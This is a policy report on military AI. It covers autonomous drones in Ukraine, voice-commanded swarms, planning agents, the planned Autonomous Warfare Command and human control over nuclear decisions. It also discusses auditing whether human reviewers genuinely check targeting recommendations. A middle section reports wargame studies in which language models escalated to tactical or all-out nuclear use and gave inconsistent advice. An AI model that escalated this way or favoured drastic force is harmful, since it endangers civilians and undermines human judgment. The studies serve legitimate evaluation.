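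### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, relaying an August 2026 Business Insider report, describes how an operator finds a target on video, selects it, then marks it for the guidance software, which keeps following it if the enemy cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. On one model, a steep dive can break the satellite connection even without jamming.

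VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (January 2026) retells one such attack near the village of Borysivka. Reconnaissance had indicated that a Russian drone crew was moving into abandoned warehouses, and jamming had brought down two ordinary attack drones. A pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance, while his navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the building. The pilot locked the target and flipped a switch that gave control to the software. Video from another drone showed that the Bumblebee lost its link near the ground but still hit the warehouse wall. Nobody knows whether the strike hurt any Russian soldiers.

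The crew at Borysivka decided which building to attack, checked that they had the right one, and chose when to hand over control. They could not react to anything that happened afterwards, such as a civilian walking out of the door. A drone that covers its last 300 metres at 20 metres a second explodes 15 seconds after the human judgment. Under the American directive, this drone would normally count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

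Other drones leave more to the software. A specialist interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) describes an operator who guides a drone to the target's area, where the drone finds and identifies the target itself. The operator decides only on the area, the kinds of object in the drone's memory and whether to launch. The specialist considered it too dangerous to send a drone 200 kilometres on its own, because an error on the way could make it attack friendly troops or civilians. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would arrive two hours after the operator's decision to launch it.

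It is unclear how common such searching is. Zhluktenko said that a person remains substantially involved in every system now deployed, especially in choosing the target. But another speaker in UNN's report sees AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every published Ukrainian strike on distant Russian supply lines. Zhluktenko knows the front better than someone judging from videos, though he can't have seen every unit's drones. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can choose and attack targets without an operator.

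VTC News reports that fully piloted drones were still the majority in January and caused most of the casualties. The Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to its maker's documents. In October LB.ua said the use of AI-guided drones was growing and discussed dummy targets as a countermeasure, since jamming may stop working against these drones. Decoys create a new danger for civilians. A pilot watching live video might notice that a plywood tank stands beside an occupied house, but a drone that has lost its link will attack the tank anyway.

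### Swarms that take orders in plain language

In a swarm, many drones share information and divide the work among themselves. The Pentagon wants one person to command such a group without piloting any of the drones. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million in prizes for control software. The software should let any service member give orders in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). The contest has five phases, and DroneDJ (2026) reports that they begin with software alone and later include "target-related awareness and sharing".

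In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), commanders state the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said in the announcement that the human must always understand "what the system is doing and why". NextGen Defense reports that swarms must also stay within constraints set by the operator. These requirements are sensible for decisions made in advance, but they don't require a person to approve each attack.

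It is easy to leave a limit out of an order given in plain language. "Keep the bridge clear until dusk" doesn't specify whether the software may attack an ambulance, or what it should do about a lorry that has stopped on the bridge with a flat tyre. The software should turn each order into a list of permitted targets, areas, times and numbers, and wait for the commander to confirm the list before launching anything.

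A limit on engagements also has to cover the whole swarm. If 50 drones may each attack twice, the commander has allowed 100 attacks. A shared limit of ten attacks works only while the drones can exchange their attack counts, so a commander who expects jamming should divide the ten among them before launch.

Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The commander chose a group that no longer exists, so it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to it. She could settle this in advance by ordering the swarm to return or request approval again if it doesn't find the formation together.

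### Software agents that plan several steps

A software agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the last. An agent told to find out why an enemy radar has gone quiet might send a surveillance drone, search old reports, reserve an aircraft and draft a strike request. An officer who approves only the strike has not approved the drone's flight, which may have crossed a border. The chance of an error also grows with each step. If each of eight steps has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, all eight are right only about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

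Requiring a person to approve every step would cancel the gain in speed. A better rule would let an agent read, calculate and draft freely, but require a person's approval before it does anything that people outside the headquarters would notice or that nobody can undo. According to Just Security, such agents don't clearly fit any category in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

The January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) orders a project, Agent Network, to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A second project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. The unclassified text never mentions human approval or human judgment, though the memorandum also has a classified annex. The memorandum also calls for new AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release, which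 leaves little time to learn how they fail.

The memorandum creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than statute, so the memorandum's wording might allow the board to waive parts of it. Nothing public suggests that the board has done so, and the directive has its own waiver procedure.

In June, when the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management and targeting, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a firmer assurance that the network of agents would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports. The April targeting doctrine, which foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

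### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the army or navy. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service would also set up its own component command.

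An internal Pentagon memorandum of November 30 sets a January 7 deadline for nominating the commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin work on October 1, 2027. The command's approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly and win "the cost exchange". The quoted mission doesn't mention human judgment. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the department, so the omission isn't alarming in itself, but the command's success will depend on speed and cost.

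Congress has not settled what powers the command will have. Vincent writes that creating it requires a statute. National Law Review says the president can create it under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander, and that the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Senate's draft defence bill would authorise a similar command with more limited buying powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* (December 2026) reports doubts that this support will last. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money also depends on a separate spending bill that may not pass. According to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

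The Senate version would let the command responsible for getting drones to units quickly also carry out operational tests, and so help judge whether the drones are ready. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring the Pentagon's independent testing office to approve the results.

### Speed against accidental escalation

According to the January memorandum, "speed wins", and this is obviously true for a ship defending itself against missiles. The argument also applies to some attacks. Enemy artillery may fire and drive away within minutes, so a force that needs ten minutes to approve return fire will keep hitting positions the artillery has already left. If only one side automates this, the other loses guns and soldiers.

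The counterargument is that two automated forces can start a battle that neither government wants. Suppose one country's software answers each attack with 1.5 times the force it received, and the other's answers with 0.8 times. Although the second country has chosen restraint, each full round still multiplies the force by 1.2 (1.5 × 0.8). If a round takes 30 seconds, the force will be 38 times as great after ten minutes, or 20 rounds. Neither country could have predicted this from its own settings, and the exchange might have started with a radar error.

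Something similar happened in financial markets on May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. A five-second automatic pause in one important market gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. In a war, no exchange can halt both sides, and losses such as a destroyed ship can't be reversed within hours. The direct military evidence is thin. A 2020 RAND study reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame, but a game with invented forces can show only that this is possible.

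The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are strongest for different actions. Shooting down a missile has to happen very fast, and it destroys a weapon already on its way to kill people. Bombing the base that launched it can usually wait for a person to decide, and is far more likely to widen a war. A government could therefore automate interception within tight limits and require a person to approve attacks on another country's territory, even if the delay puts its forces at some disadvantage. The case for waiting is stronger still where a false alarm could lead to nuclear use. Return fire against artillery falls in between. In an existing war, commanders could automate it against gun positions in areas they have recently checked for civilians, with a limit on the number of shots.

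Rival governments could also tell each other some of their limits, such as the distance at which a ship's defences start firing automatically. A pilot who knew that distance could stay outside it, but so could an attacker, so navies would probably share only the limits that matter for avoiding accidents.

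## Keeping nuclear decisions with people

Most governments with nuclear weapons say that a person will always decide whether to use them. All their commitments cover the order to launch, but fewer cover the software that may warn a leader that an attack is under way, assess its severity and draft possible responses. A leader can therefore have full control of the order and still depend on that software for nearly everything she knows when she gives it.

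### What governments have promised

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint document to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain also promised in its defence AI strategy that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use.

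That October, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) repeated the joint promise. It said the United States would keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach the president.

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024). The wording covers only the decision to use the weapons.

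A month later, Congress included a provision on AI and nuclear weapons in the defence authorization act for 2025. The text, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks on messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the provision's heading as "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for opinions, not binding rules. Encode, which helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications as long as people authorise any use of the weapons.

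The present administration has confirmed the core of the promise. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* reports that in February 2026 a senior defence official told The Washington Post, in a statement about decisions to use nuclear weapons, "It remains the Department's policy that there is a human in the loop". In June President Trump repealed the 2024 framework that had forbidden agencies to remove people from actions critical to such decisions, so it is unclear whether the wider promise about informing the president still holds. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar AI only from making the decision to use nuclear weapons.

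For China, the 2024 statement is still the clearest text, because Trump and Xi's understanding of November 2026 is unwritten and, as reported, doesn't single out nuclear weapons. Russia's position is less clear. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have promised human control "in some form", the exceptions being Israel and North Korea. But Russia also inherited Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Under certain conditions, Perimeter could pass launch authority to a more junior operator, so even this system apparently left the last step to a person.

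In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it and that these states objected to its vague language. The objection has some basis, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found no shared understanding of terms such as "human control". But the nuclear states use the same terms in their own promises.

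### The work that comes before the decision

Before a leader decides anything, staff and software combine signals from satellites, radars and other sources into one picture, a process engineers call sensor fusion. They assess whether the picture shows an attack, then draft the options.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half as long. Suppose detection and assessment take 5 of the 30 minutes, getting the president and her advisers on a call takes another 5, and an order needs 8 minutes to take effect. That leaves her 12 minutes to decide. Her screen shows 200 missiles approaching, with 95 percent confidence, and a language model has drafted three possible responses. She can't check for the missiles herself. If the software has mistaken something harmless for an attack, she could start a nuclear war by accident even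 after thinking carefully and overruling all her advisers.

Her order would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording, because a person made the decision. It would satisfy the 2022 review only if people were also in the loop when the system assessed the warning. An officer who clicked "confirm" on a score he couldn't check might meet that condition.

Sensor fusion can also hide a disagreement that she needs to know about. The United States has long sought confirmation from two kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles later. If software merges their readings into one score, 70 percent might mean that both provide fairly strong evidence of an attack. It might also mean that the satellites clearly detected a launch and the radars detected nothing, which would be a good reason to wait.

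According to the Nuclear Posture Review, American forces are meant to survive an initial attack, so the country doesn't rely on launching before enemy missiles land, and there should be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. But the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack, and a president who believed that most of the country's missiles were about to be destroyed might use it.

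US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, wants AI to help with the preparatory work. General Anthony Cotton, its commander until late 2025, said in speeches and testimony that AI could process the growing volume of data faster and so speed up human decisions. He also said AI must never make the decision itself, a limit that permits its use in all three kinds of preparatory work.

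The extent of AI's use in nuclear systems is mostly secret. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work at the Pentagon, though the Pentagon was still adding AI to the cyber defences of nuclear command networks. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, describes AI as gradually starting to enter command and early-warning systems.

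### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. Its computers used satellites to watch American missile fields, and they reported a launch and then four more, with the highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the software classified as the heat of rocket engines.

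Petrov was an engineer and knew several things the computers did not take into account. He had been trained to expect an enormous American first strike, so an attack with only five missiles made little sense. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although missiles would have taken some minutes to come into their view. He later said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false.

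A hypothetical example shows how much such knowledge can matter. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack tonight is 1 in 100,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real. Suppose also that 2 percent of real attacks would involve as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms look that small. Then only about one five-missile alarm in 2,500 is real.

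In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack tonight might be 1 in 100. An alarm would then be real about 91 percent of the time, or 29 percent if it showed only five missiles. The software and its reliability rating are the same in every case. A program could do this arithmetic too, but somebody would have to supply the numbers, and there is no record of real nuclear missile attacks to measure them from.

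Petrov's decision can't show that people generally judge well, because it is only one case, though it is often cited as proof that people should stay in charge. Much of the story comes from his own later accounts. He said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would probably have reported an attack. He also didn't control any missiles, so his superiors might have caught the false alarm without him. And if an officer had ever made the opposite choice and caused a nuclear war, few people would be left to study the case. Three weeks before Petrov's decision, Soviet officers mistook a Korean airliner for a spy plane and ordered a fighter to shoot it down, killing all 269 people aboard.

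The Petrov case is better evidence for giving officers what he had, including a second kind of sensor and enough technical knowledge to doubt the first. He also felt able to call the alarm false. The army didn't encourage other officers to do the same, and it reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly that night.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models do when they play or advise nuclear leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

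In 95 percent of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. This may overstate their use, because the count seems to include every option above that threshold, and some of those were only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it. The other two wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen drastic nuclear options. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

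The effect of deadlines is more relevant to early warning. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who tested the model only in games without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

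Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested models as advisers rather than as players. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers created versions in which the models advised different real countries. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent of responses. Together, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use about 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies.

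The 95 percent and 2 percent results conflict less than they appear to. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being to use nuclear weapons, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The competitive setting probably explains much of the remaining gap, since the models were playing to win.

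The main objection is that such simulations are weak evidence of how a real AI adviser would behave. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The models advising leaders had to pick from five options and couldn't ask for more information or suggest calling an ally. Neither study had people do the same task for comparison. A government would also give its own system different instructions and data, and have staff check its output. So the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts of what a real adviser would recommend.

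The findings on consistency are harder to dismiss. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If staff ask such a model once, they can't tell whether its draft reflects the evidence or chance. They could ask it repeatedly and show the leader how much the answers vary. But a model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

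### What a fuller commitment would cover

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. To protect the whole decision, a commitment would need a rule for each step of it.

| Step | Written commitments that reach it | What a fuller commitment would require |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a warning | The 2022 joint document and the 2022 US review | Trained officers see each kind of sensor separately and can declare an alarm false. A machine's score never counts as confirmation. |
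| Drafting options | The same two, in general terms | People check every option, include waiting among them, and tell the leader what a machine wrote. |
| Giving the order | All of them | A person decides, and nothing launches automatically if the leaders are dead or out of contact. |
| Carrying it out | The 2022 documents and the US defence act for 2025 | People confirm that the order is genuine and act on it at the launch site. |
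| Ending nuclear use | The 2022 US review, explicitly | People can recall or stop forces wherever the weapon allows it. |

These rules would stop a government from treating an AI program's conclusion as a fact that nobody needs to check. They would still allow AI in early warning systems, which have always needed computers. A program that identified reflected sunlight could have helped Petrov.

States resist inspection of their warning systems for the same reason they keep weapon software secret. An enemy who learned how officers check a warning could hide an attack, fake one, or plan one around the minutes the checks take.

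Some governments may also gain from leaving rivals unsure whether their nuclear weapons are automated. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested reactions to automated nuclear threats among more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. Participants read about a Russian attack on Estonia and a threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. When a machine controlled the threat, the citizens were over 13 percent more likely to believe it, and the members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to support backing down. Most participants didn't change their position. Even so, a government could gain by pretending to have automated its weapons, and inspectors would expose the bluff.

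*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) recognises that agreements on AI are hard to verify and includes self-imposed limits among the ways to manage the risk. Governments could publish the steps at which they require a person and exchange accounts of past false alarms, which would reveal less than sharing the software would. Rivals couldn't be sure that the limits were real. But a government has good reason to keep them even if its rivals cheat, because a false alarm in its own system could lead it to start a nuclear war.

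## Recording decisions, auditing them and assigning responsibility

After a strike, a surveillance order or a false alarm, investigators need records to determine whether the human reviewer exercised any judgment. American rules require some of these records but cover the software better than the reviewer. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut most of the staff who investigate civilian deaths. Even when investigators find an error, the law may not hold any individual responsible.

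### What a record has to contain

Suppose a commander approves a strike on the warehouse from the earlier example, which a database lists as a drone storage site although a furniture maker now uses it. If investigators have only her signature, they can't tell whether she ignored a warning that the entry was old or never saw one. She may be to blame if she ignored a warning, but if she never saw one, the fault may lie with whoever designed the display or maintained the database.

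| Item | Invented entry for the warehouse | What it would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Installed two days before the strike | Whether testers had approved this version |
| Inputs | Two images and a three-year-old database entry | Whether the software had current evidence |
| Recommendation | Strike, ranked sixth of 80 | What the software proposed before anyone edited it |
| Stated confidence | 94 percent | Whether targets with such scores usually turn out to be correct |
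| What the reviewer saw | Label, map and score, with the date on a second page | Whether she could have noticed the problem |
| Review time | 40 seconds, second page never opened | Whether she could have read the file |
| Changes | An analyst deleted "not confirmed" | Who altered the file, and when |
| Approval | Names of the lawyer and the commander, with times | Who advised and who decided |

Investigators will probably find it hardest to reconstruct what the reviewer saw. Software often builds a screen from live data, so if someone corrects the database after the strike, the same screen will look different to an investigator. The system has to save the screen, or the exact data behind it, at the moment of approval. The military should also keep the version of the model it used so that investigators can run the same inputs again, although a language model may give a different answer the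 second time.

### What current rules and systems keep

Directive 3000.09 and ICD 505, the intelligence agencies' AI directive, call for auditable or traceable data, but neither requires agencies to record how long a reviewer looked at a recommendation or which pages she opened. The FBI's rule that staff write down why they are searching for information about an American is unusual because it preserves a person's reason.

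Less is known about what the systems record. The monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, which might help the Department find misuse but wouldn't show whether anyone checked the answer. Palantir advertises its software's audit logs, but neither the company nor the Pentagon appears to have published what Maven records about its reviewers.

The Cove proposes a procedure that would leave a better record. Before a strike, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and any warning about where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each one by name. Afterwards the unit files a record of the model, the confidence score, the checks and any doubts about the training data, and a higher headquarters reviews these records together. This would take only seconds per strike, though a tired crew could recite the four items without thinking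 about them.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the military AI bills that senators introduced in 2026 and finds that they give little guidance on what information to keep. Most of the bills focus on technical failures, and few require reports of civilian harm or of reviewers relying too much on software. The House defence bill would order Directive 3000.09 updated to also cover software meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions related to the use of force. The update would have to require auditability and traceability, so it could extend record-keeping to programs like Maven.

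### How an auditor detects approval that is only formal

Suppose tests put a targeting system's error rate at 5 percent. A thousand recommendations should then contain about 50 errors. If reviewers rejected two recommendations, they caught at most 4 percent of the errors, and possibly none, since both may have been sound. Chance is unlikely to explain so few rejections, because the number of errors in a thousand would usually fall between about 36 and 64, and two out of 36 is still less than 6 percent.

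One possible innocent explanation is that the software performs much better in the field than it did in tests, but its true error rate would have to be 0.4 percent or lower for reviewers to have caught even half of the errors. Another possibility is that analysts removed most of the errors before the list reached the reviewers, in which case the auditor should be able to find records of the analysts' rejections.

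The auditor can settle the question by picking 200 of the 998 approved recommendations at random and having independent analysts check them against fresh evidence. If 48 errors got through, the sample should contain nine or ten of them. If the analysts find none, the error rate among approved recommendations is probably below 1.5 percent, and the reviewers had few errors to catch.

The auditor should also check the rejected recommendations. A unit that knows auditors count rejections could reject 50 recommendations at random. It would appear to have caught every expected error, but on average it would have caught only two or three and rejected 47 or 48 sound recommendations.

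Review time is easier to measure. Reviewers who typically close a file of six images and four pages of text after 12 seconds are not reading it. But 12 seconds may be enough for an officer who studied the target at a morning briefing, and a file may stay open for ten minutes because the reviewer went for coffee. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave files open on purpose. A better sign is whether they spend longer on harder cases. A reviewer who takes about 20 seconds whether the software's confidence is 99 percent or 60 percent is probably not using the confidence score.

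Auditors can use planted errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80 percent, and also reject 20 real errors, there were probably about 25 real errors in total (20/0.8), five of which they missed. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the reviewers in the first example also caught 80 percent of planted errors, their two rejections would imply two or three real errors, although testing predicted 50. That would mean either that the planted errors were too easy to spot or that the software had improved enormously, and the auditor could tell which from the random sample.

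A test with only a few planted errors gives an unreliable result. A reviewer who catches eight of ten might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. The test is also easy to game. Colleagues can warn each other or notice that planted files lack a normal reference number, and a manager who wants a good score can choose obvious mistakes. Someone outside the unit should therefore plant the errors.

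### Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

Some errors are discovered only if someone investigates what happened on the ground. The Pentagon launched a programme for this in 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its specialists also helped before strikes, for example by watching who entered a building to make sure it was a military headquarters and not a school. More than 150 of these specialists worked at the Pentagon and in commands around the world, but only about two dozen remained by August 2026, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026).

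The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a central part of the programme, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the center scrapped a database of civilian harm and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

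According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, service members also use Maven and a program called AskSage to assess the civilian environment. AI could help nine people read far more reports. But if staff use Maven to choose a target and then to check who lives nearby, one outdated record could mislead them both times.

Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these cuts against military advice. He had asked top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping one small central office and closing the programme. Rose told NPR that all of them opposed cuts and said the programme helped them do their jobs. The commanders evidently didn't see the specialists as a hindrance, although Hegseth has long complained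 that lawyers and bureaucrats hinder soldiers.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) examined the programme in May 2026. A year earlier, the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Officials stopped holding meetings, lost or reassigned staff and halted some funding before anyone formally decided the programme's future. The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

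Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, replied that the programme seemed to be "gutted". The center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026).

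Cutting investigators also makes any count of errors less reliable. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties in the Iran war, only Minab matched an American strike. NPR's sources knew of scores of incidents that deserved at least an initial review, though they attributed many to Israel. Both accounts could be true, but The Intercept reports that Cooper also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and the abandoned database could have helped with that. According to Truthout, Southern Command told Airwars, a British monitoring group, that it had no infrastructure for handling such reports.

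The Pentagon still publishes a total. *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025, excluding people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the past year's civilian casualties. That is plausible, though nobody has measured the effect. A plan to restore part of the programme would give it about 70 specialists, but Hegseth had not approved the plan by August 31.

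### Who can inspect the records

Several bodies could carry out the audits described above, but few have both full access and people who can test AI.

| Body | What it can see | Technical staff | A finding on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Department records and staff, though the secretary can block some inquiries on security grounds | Auditors, including computer specialists | In 2020, some offices and contractors did not consistently protect AI data |
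| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and documents, with the power to subpoena | Few of their own, but GAO does technical reviews for them | In GAO's 2026 survey, three of ten officials didn't know if anyone would monitor their system |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Executive-branch records on counterterrorism | A small staff that has included technologists | A 2025 staff report recommended keeping airport facial recognition voluntary |
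| US courts | Evidence in the cases before them; the surveillance court sees secret material | None permanently, but judges can appoint experts | None directly on AI; the reported ruling on search filters comes closest |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | British agencies' surveillance records and systems | Inspectors and a panel of technology advisers | Apparently none published |
| Canada's intelligence review agency (NSIRA) | Nearly all federal records on national security, except cabinet secrets | Some technical specialists | Apparently none published |

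President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, and appointing a successor took nearly a year. Just Security reports concerns that the successor, who had earlier links to the administration, may not be independent. The May report is some evidence that the office can still criticise the department. That month the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) also announced an evaluation of how Southern Command runs its targeting cycle. This would be a good opportunity to examine how reviewers there treat software recommendations.

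Congress may ask more questions in 2027. Greenberg Traurig reports that House Democrats plan to revive the Armed Services Committee's oversight and investigations subcommittee. The subcommittee could ask the Pentagon for rejection rates and review times, which would take less work than a full inquiry.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have five members from both parties, but Trump removed its Democrats in January 2025, and by April 2026 only one member, a Republican, was left. The Record, a news site, reports that without a quorum the board couldn't open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that the board had already approved. A judge ruled in May 2025 that the firings were illegal, but the board still had no quorum that September, according to its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

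The board has kept publishing staff reports under rules it adopted in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, dismissed one as a call for more warrantless spying from a board that Trump had purged. The report may still be accurate, but no member who disagreed remained on the board to write a dissent.

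American courts usually avoid reviewing the military's choice of targets. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied both links and sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the decision to strike was a political question that judges could not review. The owners of a warehouse wrongly identified as a target would probably lose a similar suit.

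Britain's commissioner and Canada's agency are better placed to audit intelligence work, because they can inspect files without waiting for someone to complain. In 2019 the British commissioner found serious failures in how MI5, the domestic security service, stored and deleted intercepted data. Inspectors could use the same powers to check how analysts handle flags raised by software, though the MI5 case didn't involve AI. The commissioner doesn't review military strikes.

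### What secrecy prevents

Armed forces have good reasons to keep decision logs secret. A log could reveal which sensor found a target, or the confidence score below which commanders don't strike. Inspectors with security clearance can still read the logs, but they often can't tell the public what they found. One entry from the DoW Office of Inspector General lists 14 open recommendations from a classified evaluation. Outsiders can't learn what the recommendations are or judge whether the department's delay matters.

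Secrecy also prevents outside experts from repeating the government's tests, and families from learning why a strike happened. People flagged by surveillance software usually never find out, so they can't correct a mistake or challenge it in court.

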